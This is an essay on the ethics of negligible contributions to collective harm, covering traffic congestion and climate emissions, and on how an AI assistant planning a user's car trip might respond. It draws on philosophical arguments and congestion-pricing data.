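# Negligible contributions to collective harm, and whether an AI assistant should refuse to make them

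## How small acts add up to harm, and where an assistant comes in

Collective harm is harm that many people's acts produce together, although no single act seems to make the outcome worse. Traffic congestion, climate damage and depleted fisheries are common examples. Philosophers have argued for about fifty years over whether it is wrong to add a little to such a harm. AI assistants advise users or act on their instructions, and their spread raises the further question of whether an assistant working for one person has any reason to refuse to make such a contribution, to warn about it or to offer an alternative.

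Suppose a user has to be on the far side of a city at nine on a weekday morning and asks an assistant to plan the drive. The car takes fifty minutes in rush-hour traffic and the train takes seventy. The user wants to arrive on time and save the twenty minutes. The provider, the company that trains the model behind the assistant and sets its general rules, wants a satisfied customer and a model that follows those rules. Drivers further back in the queue, passengers on a bus stuck behind it, and residents who breathe the exhaust also have a stake, though they aren't part of the conversation. They would all be slightly better off with one car fewer, if one car makes any difference.

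An assistant can serve this user perfectly without resolving that conflict. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect large populations of AI agents to work as personal assistants and representatives, and point out that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. For example, if ten thousand assistants each find the best drive for one person, they can fill the same road.

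### The no-difference argument

The user's obvious defence is that the road will be just as slow without one more car. The argument has the following steps.

1. The outcome is equally bad whether or not the person acts.
2. An act is wrong because of an outcome only if it makes that outcome worse.
3. So the act is not wrong because of that outcome.

This is the no-difference argument, which philosophers also call inconsequentialism or the inefficacy objection. The drive might still be wrong for an unrelated reason, such as the user having promised the car to someone else. But every driver can make the same argument, and if they are all right, a great deal of avoidable harm comes about without anyone having done wrong by causing it.

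A stronger version of the argument concludes that the person has no reason at all to hold back. Nefsky tries to answer this version in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. The difference matters for an assistant because refusing to plan the drive would seem to require that the drive is wrong, or close to it, while briefly mentioning the train requires only some reason to prefer the train. If the stronger version is sound, concern for the other people on the road doesn't give the assistant a reason even to mention the train.

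The argument is especially awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. The acts seem wrong because of what results when everyone does them, so consequentialists should be able to explain why they are wrong. But *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) explains that if premise 1 holds, a consequentialist cannot condemn any one of the acts, because the results of holding back would have been no better.

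People often accept premise 1 for bad reasons. The city will have congestion whatever the user does, but Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, notes that many problems come in degrees, so an act can make a problem worse even if the problem would exist anyway. He adds that a small effect on a very big problem is still an effect. To defend premise 1 properly, the user would have to show that the extra car makes the queue no worse at all. Whether this is true depends on how the harm builds up.

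### Three ways in which harm builds up

It helps to keep two quantities apart. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, distinguishes the impact of many acts, which instruments can measure (voltage, tonnes of gas, cars per hour), from the harm that the impact does. In his model every contribution raises the impact. More impact never means less harm, but it need not mean more harm each time. Three structures fit this description:

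- Harm can grow smoothly with every act: each car that joins a full road lengthens the wait of the people behind it by a moment.
- Harm can come in steps: villagers take extra fish from a lake without damage until one fish too many leaves the stock too small to renew itself.
- Harm can come in steps that nobody can feel: each factory adds one speck to the haze, no one can see the difference a speck makes, and the sky turns grey.

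The lake and the haze are Kagan's examples. He calls the lake a triggering case; the more usual name is a threshold case.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on the kind of case. Where harm grows smoothly, it is false, and the remaining question is how much worse the act makes things and for whom. Economists who put a price on congestion take this view of a car trip. In a threshold case, premise 1 is true of most acts and badly false of a few. The haze is the hardest of the three. If all that matters is how the sky looks, and no speck alters how it looks, then the chance that one factory's speck does harm is zero, not just small. Some philosophers answer that a person can be made worse off without being able to notice it, and anyone who believes in such imperceptible harms can reject premise 1 here too. Kagan argues that pure cases of this third kind do not exist, while Spiekermann thinks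 that they do.

It is also not obvious which structure a real harm has. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, treats climate change as a threshold case with several unknown tipping points, but she acknowledges that other authors class it with the haze, or as a "compound" case in which harm needs several different kinds of contributing factor. The economist and philosopher John Broome has argued that some climate damage is continuous; for example, people work harder for their water as water tables sink. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, replies that a drive might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre without adding to the damage the sea does. Kagan suspects that many cases are mixtures, and rush-hour traffic looks like one of them, since each car adds a little delay and occasionally a junction locks up.

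### Expected harm

In a threshold case, people usually can't tell which act will matter. The standard approach is to calculate an act's expected harm by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results.

In a version of the lake example with invented numbers, a fisher knows that 49 others will each take one extra fish. She also knows that the stock will crash if the extra catch reaches a threshold, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 50, and that the village would then lose 10,000 meals. Her extra fish is pivotal, meaning that the crash would not have happened without it, only if the threshold is 50. At any lower threshold, the others cause the crash by themselves.

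Expected harm of her fish: (1/50 × 10,000 meals) + (49/50 × 0 meals) = 200 meals.

Expected gain from her fish: 1 meal.

So she should leave the fish in the lake, even though there is only a 1 in 50 chance that taking it would change anything. Venkatesh compares the choice to pulling the trigger of a gun with one of its several chambers loaded. The blog post *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) uses the term "rounding to zero" fallacy for treating a tiny chance of a huge effect as no chance at all.

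Premise 1 is true of the fisher's act in 49 cases out of 50, so the calculation does not refute it. The calculation does show that she cannot safely rely on premise 1, and that premise 2 is too lax if it excuses people whenever a risk happens not to come true. Nefsky nonetheless classes the reply as an attempt to deny premise 1, since its defenders insist that the act at least might make a difference. Many acts with a bad expected result turn out well, so Kagan says only that consequentialists condemn such acts, and leaves open whether that makes them wrong.

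The result also depends on the probability. If the fisher had a 1 in 50,000 chance of being pivotal, her expected harm would be a fifth of a meal, and she could take the fish. In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden further argues that some threshold cases involve infinities, which make the calculation fail, and that some collective harms are not threshold cases.

An act can have a large effect and still make no difference, because someone else would do it otherwise. Venkatesh calls this pre-emption, and assistants face it constantly. Suppose the assistant refuses to plan the drive. The user opens a map instead and joins the same queue. Premise 1 may then be false of the user's drive but true of the assistant's help. If the user is certain to plan the drive another way, expected harm gives no reason to refuse, because there is not even a small chance that the assistant's help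 makes a difference. The no-difference argument therefore arises twice in this request, once about the trip and once about planning it, and each needs a separate answer.

### Replies that grant the first premise

Other philosophers accept that the act changes nothing but reject premise 2. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped most of the later debate, proposed that an act can be wrong even if it hurts nobody by itself, if it belongs to a set of acts that together hurt people. Christopher Kutz holds people accountable for what they intentionally take part in, whatever effect their own share had. Garrett Cullity argues that if a group has a duty to prevent a harm, a member who leaves the work to the rest treats them unfairly. People who object by asking "what if everyone did that?" also reject premise 2, as do most people who appeal to complicity or personal integrity.

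Nefsky objects to Parfit by asking what makes a given act part of the set of acts that together cause harm. A driver whose car makes no difference to the queue can say that the harmful set consists of the other cars. Kutz's view answers this by counting an act as part of the set when the person intends to do their part in a joint project, but people driving to work have no joint project and only happen to be on the same road.

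In a later paper, *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) raises a more general objection, which also applies to the car trip. An assistant might tell the user to take the train to do their part in easing traffic. If the traffic is no lighter as a result, it is hard to see what part they played. If the point is to express solidarity with the people stuck in traffic, the user could drive and put a sticker on the bumper. So either the reply relies on an unstated assumption that taking the train helps, or it gives a reason that the user can satisfy without giving up the car. I think this objection is right about bare appeals to participation, but less clearly right about appeals to fairness, where the complaint comes from people who did give something up.

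Nefsky proposes that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to which outcome occurs. In Asker's (2023) restatement in *The problem of collective impact*, an act can help as long as the outcome might fail to occur partly because too few people act, and might occur partly because enough do. While both are possible, each person has a reason to act. Asker objects that the account fails the tests Nefsky used to reject its rivals. One of those tests is that the reason must be strong enough to outweigh a minor convenience, such as saving twenty minutes on the way to an appointment.

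Some people accept the conclusion instead, as Walter Sinnott-Armstrong does for a Sunday drive for fun. People who buy offsets, paying for emission cuts or removals elsewhere to cancel their own emissions, don't have to dispute the argument either, because they are trying to make premise 1 true.

### What an assistant can do

An assistant has other options besides complying and refusing. It can plan the drive and tell the user that it falls in the worst hour for traffic and will add to the queue. It can suggest an alternative, such as the train or a later start. It can change a default, such as by listing the train first and keeping the car one tap away. It can also ask whether nine o'clock is fixed or whether the user has something heavy to carry.

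These responses differ in how much they burden the user and in how much justification they need. A refusal withholds the help the user came for, and the user will probably drive anyway, using a map on the same phone. A sentence about the train takes a few seconds to read, and some users will then take the train, so this mildest response may well have a larger expected effect than a refusal. Changing a default is also a small burden, but the user may not notice it, which raises a question of honesty that a plain suggestion does not. Asking takes one exchange and can show that the user has a good reason to drive, such as a cello to carry and a fixed appointment.

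Often the assistant needs no view about collective harm. If leaving at half past nine would cut the drive to thirty minutes and the appointment can move, a good assistant mentions this for the user's own sake. Requests are difficult when, as in the one above, driving is better for the user but slightly worse for everyone else.

The assistant differs in two ways from a private person who faces the same choice. First, it acts on someone else's choice, since the trip, the appointment and the twenty minutes are the user's. Second, the same model answers many users, so how it treats this request is in practice a response policy, a way of answering all requests of the kind.

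## A Sunday drive for fun: the claim that one person's emissions make no difference

In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) imagines taking a gas-guzzling SUV out for a drive on a Sunday afternoon, purely because he enjoys it. Unlike the user with a nine o'clock appointment, he doesn't need to make the trip. If climate change makes any everyday car trip wrong, it should make this one wrong. He argues that no defensible moral principle shows that the drive is wrong.

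He denies only that the drive breaks a moral obligation and that someone could justifiably accuse the driver of wrongdoing. He allows that staying at home may be morally better, that people who save fuel deserve praise, and that regular joyriders should perhaps feel ashamed. *It's Not My Fault* places the main duty on governments, with a special duty on the United States, and gives individuals the duty to get their governments to act. In his view, it is better to enjoy the drive while campaigning to make it illegal than to stay at home and do nothing to change the law.

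The political duty is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. A single letter to a legislator probably changes nothing either, so if making no difference excuses the drive, it seems to excuse political inaction too.

### Testing the principles

Sinnott-Armstrong collects the principles that might forbid the drive and looks for a fault in each. The main principles are below.

| Proposed principle | His reply |
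|---|---|
| Do not harm others. | The drive does not cause anyone's harm. |
| Do not add to the risk of harm. | A principle strict enough to forbid the drive would also forbid exercise, which makes people breathe out more carbon dioxide. |
| Do not make a problem worse. | Climate change is worse only if more people or animals suffer, and this drive hurts none. |
| Do not act on a maxim that you could not want everyone to adopt. | The joyrider's maxim passes this test. |
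| Do not do what would be disastrous if everyone did it. | It would be disastrous if nobody had children, but any one person may decide not to. |
| Do not join a group whose acts together cause harm. | In an airport so loud that people miss their flights, one more person may talk loudly, because the noise will be there anyway. |
| Do not act from a vice. | Enjoying a drive that harms nobody is not a vice. |
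| Do not do what ought to be illegal. | Governments should raise the tax on petrol, but nobody has to send in the extra money before they do. |

The replies about making the problem worse, about vice and about joining a group all assume that the drive itself hurts nobody. If that assumption is false, several of the principles apply to the drive after all.

### Whether the drive causes harm

The drive is not necessary for climate change, which will happen even if the driver stays at home. It is also not sufficient, because one person's driving would not warm the planet unless many other people also burned fuel.

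Sinnott-Armstrong sees that this doesn't settle the matter. Suppose it takes three people to push a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, and he joins five who are already pushing. His push is neither necessary nor sufficient for the passenger's death, yet he accepts that he causes harm. He explains that this is because he intends the harm and his act is unusual. People likewise blame a fire on the match and not on the oxygen in the room because the match is unusual. The Sunday driver intends no harm and does what a great many people do. *It's Not My Fault* compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already in flood.

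In *Don't Join the Joyride*, Skjerve and Lavik (2019) distinguish two senses of "unusual." An act can be unusual because it changes how things were or because most people don't do it. Many people strike matches, so striking one is unusual only in the first sense, and every joyride is unusual in that sense too. In the second sense, the excuse that an act isn't unusual would also have covered people who supported slavery in the American South. They add that a driver who foresees severe harm from many such drives may be at fault even without intending that harm.

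The argument about necessity also leaves out Venkatesh's point that problems come in degrees. The drive can be unnecessary for climate change as a whole but necessary for one flood or one death. Sinnott-Armstrong answers that nobody can trace a storm, flood or heatwave to his drive. That is true, but it shows only that nobody could identify the harm if there were any.

Baylor Johnson had reached a similar conclusion in 2003 from the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource, such as a pasture, each take a little more until they ruin it. Johnson argues that no one person takes enough to damage the commons, and that the only reason to hold back alone would be to prevent the ruin. Since one person's restraint can't reasonably be expected to do that, he concludes that it is pointless, not just optional, which makes this the stronger version of the no-difference argument. But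 his argument treats the ruin as all or nothing, and restraint might still prevent part of the damage.

Johnson and Sinnott-Armstrong both direct people towards collective solutions. Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, calls this the Deflection Argument and illustrates it with London's coal smoke. The smog of 1952 caused an estimated 12,000 extra deaths. On this view, the victims had a complaint against the legislators who had failed to regulate smoke, but not against each household with a fire. Cullity agrees that people should support regulation, but denies that doing so removes the need to justify the harm they might do in the meantime.

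### Emergent harm, and three kinds of case

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, returned to the case with the more careful thesis that there is no moral requirement to refrain from emitting reasonable amounts of greenhouse gas solely for enjoyment. "Joyguzzling" is their word for the Sunday drive. They still allow that abstaining "may well be optimal or virtuous" (quoted in Improbable Research, *'JoyGuzzling'*, 2018). They say anyone who wants to connect a single drive to climate damage must deal with the "fiendish complexity" of the paths between them.

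They also argue that climate harm is emergent, meaning that the whole has it but the individual parts do not. Oil is yellow and slimy, but a single molecule of it is neither. Plucking one hair makes no difference to whether a man is bald. In the same way, they think it is misleading to say that individual molecules of greenhouse gas increase climate harms.

The comparison with hair is weaker than it looks. Nobody can say which hair makes the difference because "bald" is a vague word. Death is much less vague, and Cullity points out that deaths come one at a time. If a century of heavy emissions kills more people than a century of light emissions, the number of deaths must change somewhere between those two levels, even if we call the harm emergent.

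Skjerve and Lavik think that the debate runs together three different situations:

- In a drop-in-the-ocean case, each act does a tiny but real harm, like pinching someone's finger for a second.
- In an overkill case, the harm will happen whatever the person does. Their example is an airline passenger who goes on eating peanuts while a doctor tries to save a man with a severe nut allergy, because the damage is already done.
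- In an emergence case, a single act does no harm but many such acts together do. If nearly everyone in a community has had the measles vaccine, one unvaccinated child endangers nobody else, but too many unvaccinated children do.

Skjerve and Lavik think the drive is wrong if it is a drop in the ocean. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong had objected that a duty to avoid every tiny harm would rule out cooked food and warm water. Skjerve and Lavik answer that people should weigh a small harm against the benefit, and that cooked food matters a great deal, while a walk can replace a joyride. They deny that the drive is an overkill case, because nobody knows that the climate has passed a point of no return or that politics can no longer reduce emissions.

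They then grant, for the sake of argument, that the drive is an emergence case with a threshold, and offer a counterexample in which they think a pharmacist should refuse a sale even though refusing would probably prevent nothing. Two men ask him for every packet of a decongestant in the shop. He suspects they will make methamphetamine from it, but the sale is an ordinary one, he doesn't intend for them to make the drug, and he expects them to go to the next shop if he refuses.

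Anyone who shares that verdict has to give up the rule that only the difference an act makes can matter. Skjerve and Lavik also infer that there is a duty in every case with the same features, because they know of no clear case where it is absent. That inference is hasty, because the pharmacist supplies particular people with the means for a particular harmful plan, while the Sunday driver isn't helping anyone with a plan.

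They also have an argument that doesn't depend on the pharmacist. Whether a person has reason to obey a norm is a different question from whether a community has reason to enforce it through praise and blame. A single drive may do no harm, but a norm against joyriding affects a great many drives, which together do severe harm. So a community could be right to discourage joyriding even if Sinnott-Armstrong is right about each driver.

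### Broome's argument from chaotic weather

Broome (2019), in *Against Denialism*, rejects the claim that the drive does no harm. He calls people who make it individual denialists, and argues that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome’s “Against Denialism”*, sets the argument out premise by premise before criticising it. In outline:

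1. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny change in it now can lead to completely different weather in a few decades.
2. The drive makes such a change. Typhoons will form at different times and places than if the driver had stayed at home. Some people who would have lived will die, and some who would have died will live.
3. The drive therefore has effects, but nobody can know whether they will be good or bad overall.
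4. When people can't know the results of an act, they should judge it by its expected results.
5. An extra tonne of carbon dioxide does harm on average. Economists estimate this average as the social cost of carbon, the total future damage from one more tonne expressed in money.
6. So the drive does expected harm, even if it happens to turn out well.

One objection is that the unforeseeable harms and benefits cancel out. Broome himself says that the drive is about as likely to do good as harm. If the drive had only chaotic effects, there would be no reason to prefer either driving or staying at home.

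An example with invented numbers shows why the cancelling is incomplete. Suppose the next century will bring 1,000 deadly storms if the driver stays at home. If he drives, chaos replaces them with 1,000 different storms in different places. He has no reason to think the new storms will be worse, so the exchange cancels out in expectation. But the drive also adds a little carbon to the air, and dangerous weather becomes more common as carbon accumulates. The expected number of storms is therefore very slightly above 1,000, and the excess is the expected harm. Cullity also answers that, on the chaotic picture, some emissions prevent disasters but more cause them.

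In this argument, chaos undermines the claim that one drive is too small to affect anybody, and warming is the reason to expect the drive's effects to be bad.

The distinction also helps answer two of Bakshi's objections. The first is that staying at home changes the weather too, so Broome's argument would condemn both options. But staying at home doesn't add the carbon from the drive, so only the random part is the same for both. The second is that the argument would forbid breathing. Scientists usually answer that breathing returns carbon that plants recently took from the air. Bakshi says Broome can't use this answer because only expected harm matters to him, but whether an act adds carbon to the air overall determines its expected harm.

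### From an average to a single drive

Bakshi's objection to step 5 is harder to answer. Economists don't observe the damage from a single drive. One model Bakshi describes compares two futures that are identical except for an extra billion tonnes of carbon emissions in one, then divides the difference in damage by a billion. A denialist can accept the result as a measure of the damage people do together but deny that any of it applies to one driver. Bakshi concludes that Broome assumes what he needs to prove.

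Cullity's reasoning suggests a reply. Let D(k) be the total harm that results if people emit k drives' worth of carbon. Then the harm from N drives is the sum of the changes that each drive makes:

D(N) − D(0) = [D(1) − D(0)] + [D(2) − D(1)] + … + [D(N) − D(N − 1)]

If the N drives do harm together, the left side is positive, so the terms on the right must average more than zero, though many may be zero and some negative. A driver who can't tell which term is his, and has no reason to think it lower than the average, should expect the average. This argument concerns only what the driver should expect to happen. It doesn't divide responsibility for climate change into equal shares, which Bakshi rightly says would need a separate argument.

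Some denialists answer that a drive that crossed a threshold would still make no difference, because another person's emissions would cross it a moment later. Cullity replies that warming that peaks at 5°C does more harm than warming that peaks at 2°C. If the peak rose from 2°C to 5°C a billionth of a degree at a time, the harm would have to increase at some of those steps. Other people's emissions don't remove the driver's addition to the final total.

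In *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, Broome (2024) summarises an earlier reply to critics in which he argued that harm is roughly proportional to cumulative emissions. If so, the average harm per unit of emissions is a good guide to the harm from one more drive, even for someone who knows how much carbon is already in the air.

Denialists dispute the step from the average harm to the harm of a single drive. They can deny that each amount of carbon corresponds to a definite amount of harm, as in the hair comparison. Or they can refuse to count extremely small probabilities, as Bakshi notes some decision theorists do. The hair comparison works badly for deaths. Ignoring tiny probabilities is also hard to defend when millions of drivers face the same choice, because together they would ignore a near certainty. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *How would we know if we made a climate difference?*,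 asks on what grounds denialists can claim that individuals cause no climate harm. The difficulty of tracing effects is as much a problem for their claim as for Broome's.

Even if Broome is right, the drive is not yet wrong. Its expected harm could be smaller than the pleasure it gives.

### Cullity's three factors

Cullity estimates the deaths caused by one person's lifetime emissions in a high-emitting country. He starts from an estimate of 300,000 deaths from climate change in 2010, projects 540,000 a year once warming settles at about 1.8°C, and assumes the effects last 1,000 years, which makes 540 million deaths in total. One person contributes about one two-billionth of the emissions.

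Expected harm: 540,000,000 deaths × 1/2,000,000,000 = 0.27 deaths.

To this Cullity adds about 290 cases of serious harm, such as losing much of one's livelihood. He regards the figures as a lower bound, because the estimates behind them leave out many kinds of damage. But the projection counts all warming since pre-industrial times, including the part that earlier generations caused. Cullity also deliberately ignores the possibility that future people will remove the gas, on the grounds that someone who creates a threat can't defend it by saying that others may avert it. In any case, a single Sunday drive accounts for only a tiny part of a lifetime's emissions.

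Most people would condemn someone for dumping toxic waste with an expected harm of a quarter of a death. Cullity thinks emissions differ from the waste in a way that comparing expected harm and cost leaves out. He adds a third factor, the person's degree of responsibility for any harm that occurs.

Cullity gives four reasons why an emitter's responsibility is lower. The emitter adds slightly to a large threat that already exists. The people in danger know about the threat and can adapt. Governments could remove it, and the full harm would occur only if they kept failing to do so for centuries. Poverty and injustice affect who is vulnerable more than any one person's emissions do. Considering all three factors, Cullity finds the case against the individual emitter inconclusive. He still concludes that most well-off people should offset their emissions, because they should join others in a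 worthwhile effort and not because of the expected harm alone.

### When an assistant plans the drive

Suppose the Sunday driver asks an assistant for a scenic route. He can still change his mind after seeing it, so the assistant's help leads to emissions only if he then freely chooses to drive. That choice could affect the expected harm of the assistant's help, or how far the assistant or its provider is responsible for the result.

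For expected harm, only the probabilities count:

Expected harm of planning = (chance of the drive with the plan − chance of the drive without it) × expected harm of the drive.

If the user has a 95% chance of driving with the plan and a 90% chance without it, planning accounts for a twentieth of the drive's expected harm. The share is small because he would probably go anyway, not because he chooses freely. If he would certainly go with a plan and certainly stay home without one, planning would account for all of the expected harm, however freely he chose.

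Another person's free choice can lower one's own responsibility without removing it. Cullity describes a person whose noise adds to the stress that sets off someone else's violence. The attacker is mainly responsible, and this affects how much quiet we can reasonably demand of the person making the noise. But Cullity also describes a hostage-taker who threatens to hurt a hostage if a bystander speaks. If the bystander speaks, he is answerable for endangering the hostage, although the hostage-taker remains fully responsible.

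The person making the noise doesn't help the attacker or know who he is. The assistant is more closely involved, because it provides the route specifically for the drive. In that respect it resembles the pharmacist, whose customers could also go elsewhere. But the pharmacist expects the buyers to commit a serious crime, while the user plans something legal that may not be wrong at all. It is hard to see how helping with the drive could be worse than taking it.

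The intervening choice therefore weakens the assistant's reason not to help. The remaining reason is too weak to justify refusing, but it can support a brief suggestion, such as a shorter route or a walk. That suggestion is compatible with Sinnott-Armstrong's position, since he allows that staying at home may be morally better.

The user's choice does less to excuse the assistant when he leaves the details to it. If he asks only for "somewhere nice" and would be equally happy with a 60-kilometre loop or a 200-kilometre one, the assistant largely decides how far he drives. He can reject the route, but he will probably take whatever it offers, so the reason to prefer the shorter loop applies almost in full.

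## One car trip at rush hour: what it costs other people

No one can trace a storm to a single Sunday drive, so philosophers can still dispute whether the drive harms anyone. A drive at rush hour also delays other people on the same road within the hour. Economists measure this effect as a marginal external cost, which is the cost that one more trip, added to the trips people are already making, imposes on everyone except the driver. It leaves out the driver's own time and fuel, which the driver already has a reason to consider.

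### How a delay nobody notices adds up to forty minutes

For an experiment with AI agents, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, use a road with a simple formula. If n of a city's N commuters take the road, each of them needs

T(n) = 20 + 80n/N minutes.

The trip takes 20 minutes on an empty road and 100 minutes if everyone drives. When one more driver joins n others, the travel time rises by 80/N minutes for each of them, so

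Marginal external cost = n × 80/N = 80n/N minutes.

Calculus gives the same result. The drivers' total travel time is n × T(n) = 20n + 80n²/N, which grows by 20 + 160n/N minutes per extra driver. The extra driver spends 20 + 80n/N of those minutes on their own trip, and the other 80n/N are added to the other drivers' trips.

If half the commuters are on the road, the marginal external cost is 40 minutes, whatever the size of the city:

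- With 50 commuters, 25 other drivers lose 1.6 minutes each.
- With a million commuters, 500,000 other drivers lose about 0.005 seconds each.

No one can notice a delay of five thousandths of a second. But as the city grows, the number of people delayed rises exactly as fast as each person's share of the delay falls, so the total stays the same. That total is each person's share multiplied by the number of people delayed, and it can be more than small even when each share is too small to notice.

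Real traffic rarely spreads a delay evenly. One person further back might miss a green light and wait a minute, while thousands of others lose nothing. If the formula is right on average, the expected total delay is still 40 minutes. So the trip can impose a real delay even if, as a driver might argue, nobody loses anything by arriving 0.005 seconds later.

On this road, the total delay a driver imposes on others equals the delay the driver suffers, since both are T(n) − 20. The user with the nine o'clock appointment has a fifty-minute drive. If it would take twenty minutes on an empty road, traffic delays the user by thirty minutes, and the user delays the other drivers by thirty minutes in total. Taking the train would add twenty minutes to the user's journey. If everyone's time counts equally, other people lose more from the drive than the user gains.

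That comparison assumes the user's car leaves the roads altogether. A user who switches to an equally crowded road imposes the same thirty minutes of delay on the people there.

### Measured costs in Beijing and New York

Comparing busy hours with quiet ones can give a misleading estimate of how much extra cars slow traffic, because rain or a crash may change both the speed and the number of people driving. Li, Purevjav and Yang (2016) avoided this problem in Beijing by using the city's driving restrictions, which change the number of cars for reasons unrelated to road conditions. With data from more than 1,500 monitoring stations, they estimated that each additional kilometre driven at rush hour costs other people about $0.15, nearly three times the estimate from an ordinary regression on the same kind of data. At that rate, a 20-kilometre drive costs other people $3. The published version,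 *The Marginal Cost of Traffic Congestion and Road Pricing*, recommends charges of 5 to 39 cents per kilometre, depending on the time and place.

On 5 January 2025, New York began charging most drivers $9 a day to enter the busiest part of Manhattan, south of 60th Street, at peak hours. Using Google Maps data, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* that average speeds in the zone at weekday peak hours rose from 8.2 to 9.7 miles per hour. But traffic also moved faster in other cities that winter, so they built a "synthetic control," a weighted combination of Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore that stands in for New York without the charge. Compared with it, speeds in the zone rose by 15%. With more months of data, Cook and colleagues lowered the estimate to 11% in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion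 Pricing*.

Other comparisons give smaller effects. Newser's *Turns Out NYC's Congestion Pricing Is Working Quite Well* cites first-year figures from the *New York Times*, which show that speeds rose by 4.5% in the zone and 1.4% in the rest of the city. But the charge also speeds up traffic outside the zone, so the rest of New York is a poor guide to what would have happened without it.

Most of the time saved went to people who never paid. Draft slides by Cook and colleagues give these daily totals for private cars:

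| | Trips | Hours saved | Saved per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips that pay the charge | 274,000 | 12,780 | 2.8 minutes |
| Trips that do not | 27.3 million | 89,930 | 12 seconds |

Few drivers would notice saving twelve seconds on a trip across Queens, but together these savings come to seven times as many hours as the drivers who paid the charge saved. If an hour is worth $40, the drivers who paid lost a total of $1.7 million a day, because the charge was more than their saved time was worth. The other drivers gained $3.6 million a day. Neither figure includes the value of what the city can do with the revenue.

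The figures also allow a rough check on the formula. Newser reports 73,000 fewer vehicles a day in the zone. Dividing the 102,710 hours saved by that number gives about 84 minutes for each vehicle no longer in the zone. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two counts cover different months and kinds of vehicle, and some drivers changed their route or hour instead of staying home. But it is at least as large as the formula's figure for a half-full road.

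The size of the effect depends heavily on the road. Cook and colleagues estimate a "congestion function" for each road, which relates speed to the density of cars. On a nearly empty road, or one far past the point where traffic breaks down, even 10% fewer cars would probably leave speeds unchanged. Between those extremes, removing a few cars can make traffic much faster. The charge reduced density by a similar amount on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but the gain in speed was more than 5 miles per hour larger on the bridge, where traffic had been on a steep part of the curve.

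The no-difference argument is stronger when it rests on the shape of this curve than when it rests only on the claim that one car is too small to matter, because one more car makes little difference to speeds at the curve's two flat ends. An assistant with live traffic data can often tell where a road is on the curve, while a driver usually can't. The assistant therefore has little reason to mention the train to someone driving on an empty motorway at ten at night, and more reason when the route crosses a bridge that is about to jam.

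The marginal external cost of the user's trip is probably lower than a formula with a fixed number of other drivers implies, because other people respond to how crowded the road is. Cook and colleagues cite research showing that new roads do little to raise speeds, because more people then drive. If the user takes the train, the slightly emptier road may likewise attract someone else. No one reacts to a single gap of 0.005 seconds, just as no one notices a delay that short, but the reactions can add up as the delays do. A charge would keep some of these new drivers away, which the user's voluntary decision to take the train doesn't do.

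Rush-hour traffic also harms people waiting for ambulances. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) compares ambulance trips across the boundary of New York's congestion pricing zone. Gioino (2026), in *New York’s congestion pricing shaved a minute off ambulance response times*, reports that the charge shortened response times inside the zone by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5 to 6%. The president of the union that represents the city's paramedics told Gothamist that his members see no reduction and that response times keep creeping up. Both could be right if response times would have risen faster without the charge. The same article quotes an estimate that each minute of cardiac arrest lowers the chance of survival by 7 to 10%, so a delay that is harmless to most people can occasionally be fatal.

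The evidence on exhaust is mixed. Cook and colleagues find little effect on air quality, while *Congestion pricing is working in New York City* (Harvey, 2025) reports on research that found cleaner air across all five boroughs.

### The same trip in carbon dioxide and dollars

The 20-kilometre drive burns 2 litres of petrol at 10 litres per 100 kilometres, a plausible rate for stop-and-go traffic. A litre weighs about 0.74 kilograms, and about 86% of that is carbon. Burning turns each kilogram of carbon into 44/12 kilograms of carbon dioxide, because each carbon atom joins two oxygen atoms.

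Emissions: 2 × 0.74 × 0.86 × 44/12 = 4.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

The social cost of carbon converts the trip's emissions into money. The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules* reports that US governments have used figures from $42 to $190 a ton since the Obama years. At those rates, the trip does between 20 and 89 cents of climate damage.

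The climate cost is much less than the cost of the delay. New York's transit authority values an hour lost in traffic at $17.09, which the Cato Institute (2025) considers low because it barely exceeds the city's minimum wage. At that rate, thirty minutes of other people's time is worth about $8.50, and at the $40 an hour that Cook and colleagues use, $20. Even the Beijing figure of $3 is more than three times the highest climate cost. If an assistant suggests taking the train and mentions only the carbon, it leaves out most of the cost to others.

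Estimates of the social cost of carbon differ mainly because of the discount rate and the damage function. The discount rate sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $138 today at a rate of 2% a year, $52 at 3%, and little more than a dollar at 7%. The $190 figure uses a rate of about 2%. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, federal guidance from 2003 set default rates of 3% and 7% and told agencies to focus on damage within the United States. In 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to return to that guidance. Carbon dioxide spreads around the world, so counting only domestic damage leaves out most of the people it affects.

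A damage function converts a rise in temperature into an economic loss. The Heritage Foundation (2025), which opposes the social cost of carbon as a metric, points out that the results are highly sensitive to such assumptions. For example, *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) added deaths from heat to the damage function of a standard model, which raised the social cost of carbon from $37 to $258 a tonne. That would raise the cost of the user's trip to about $1.20.

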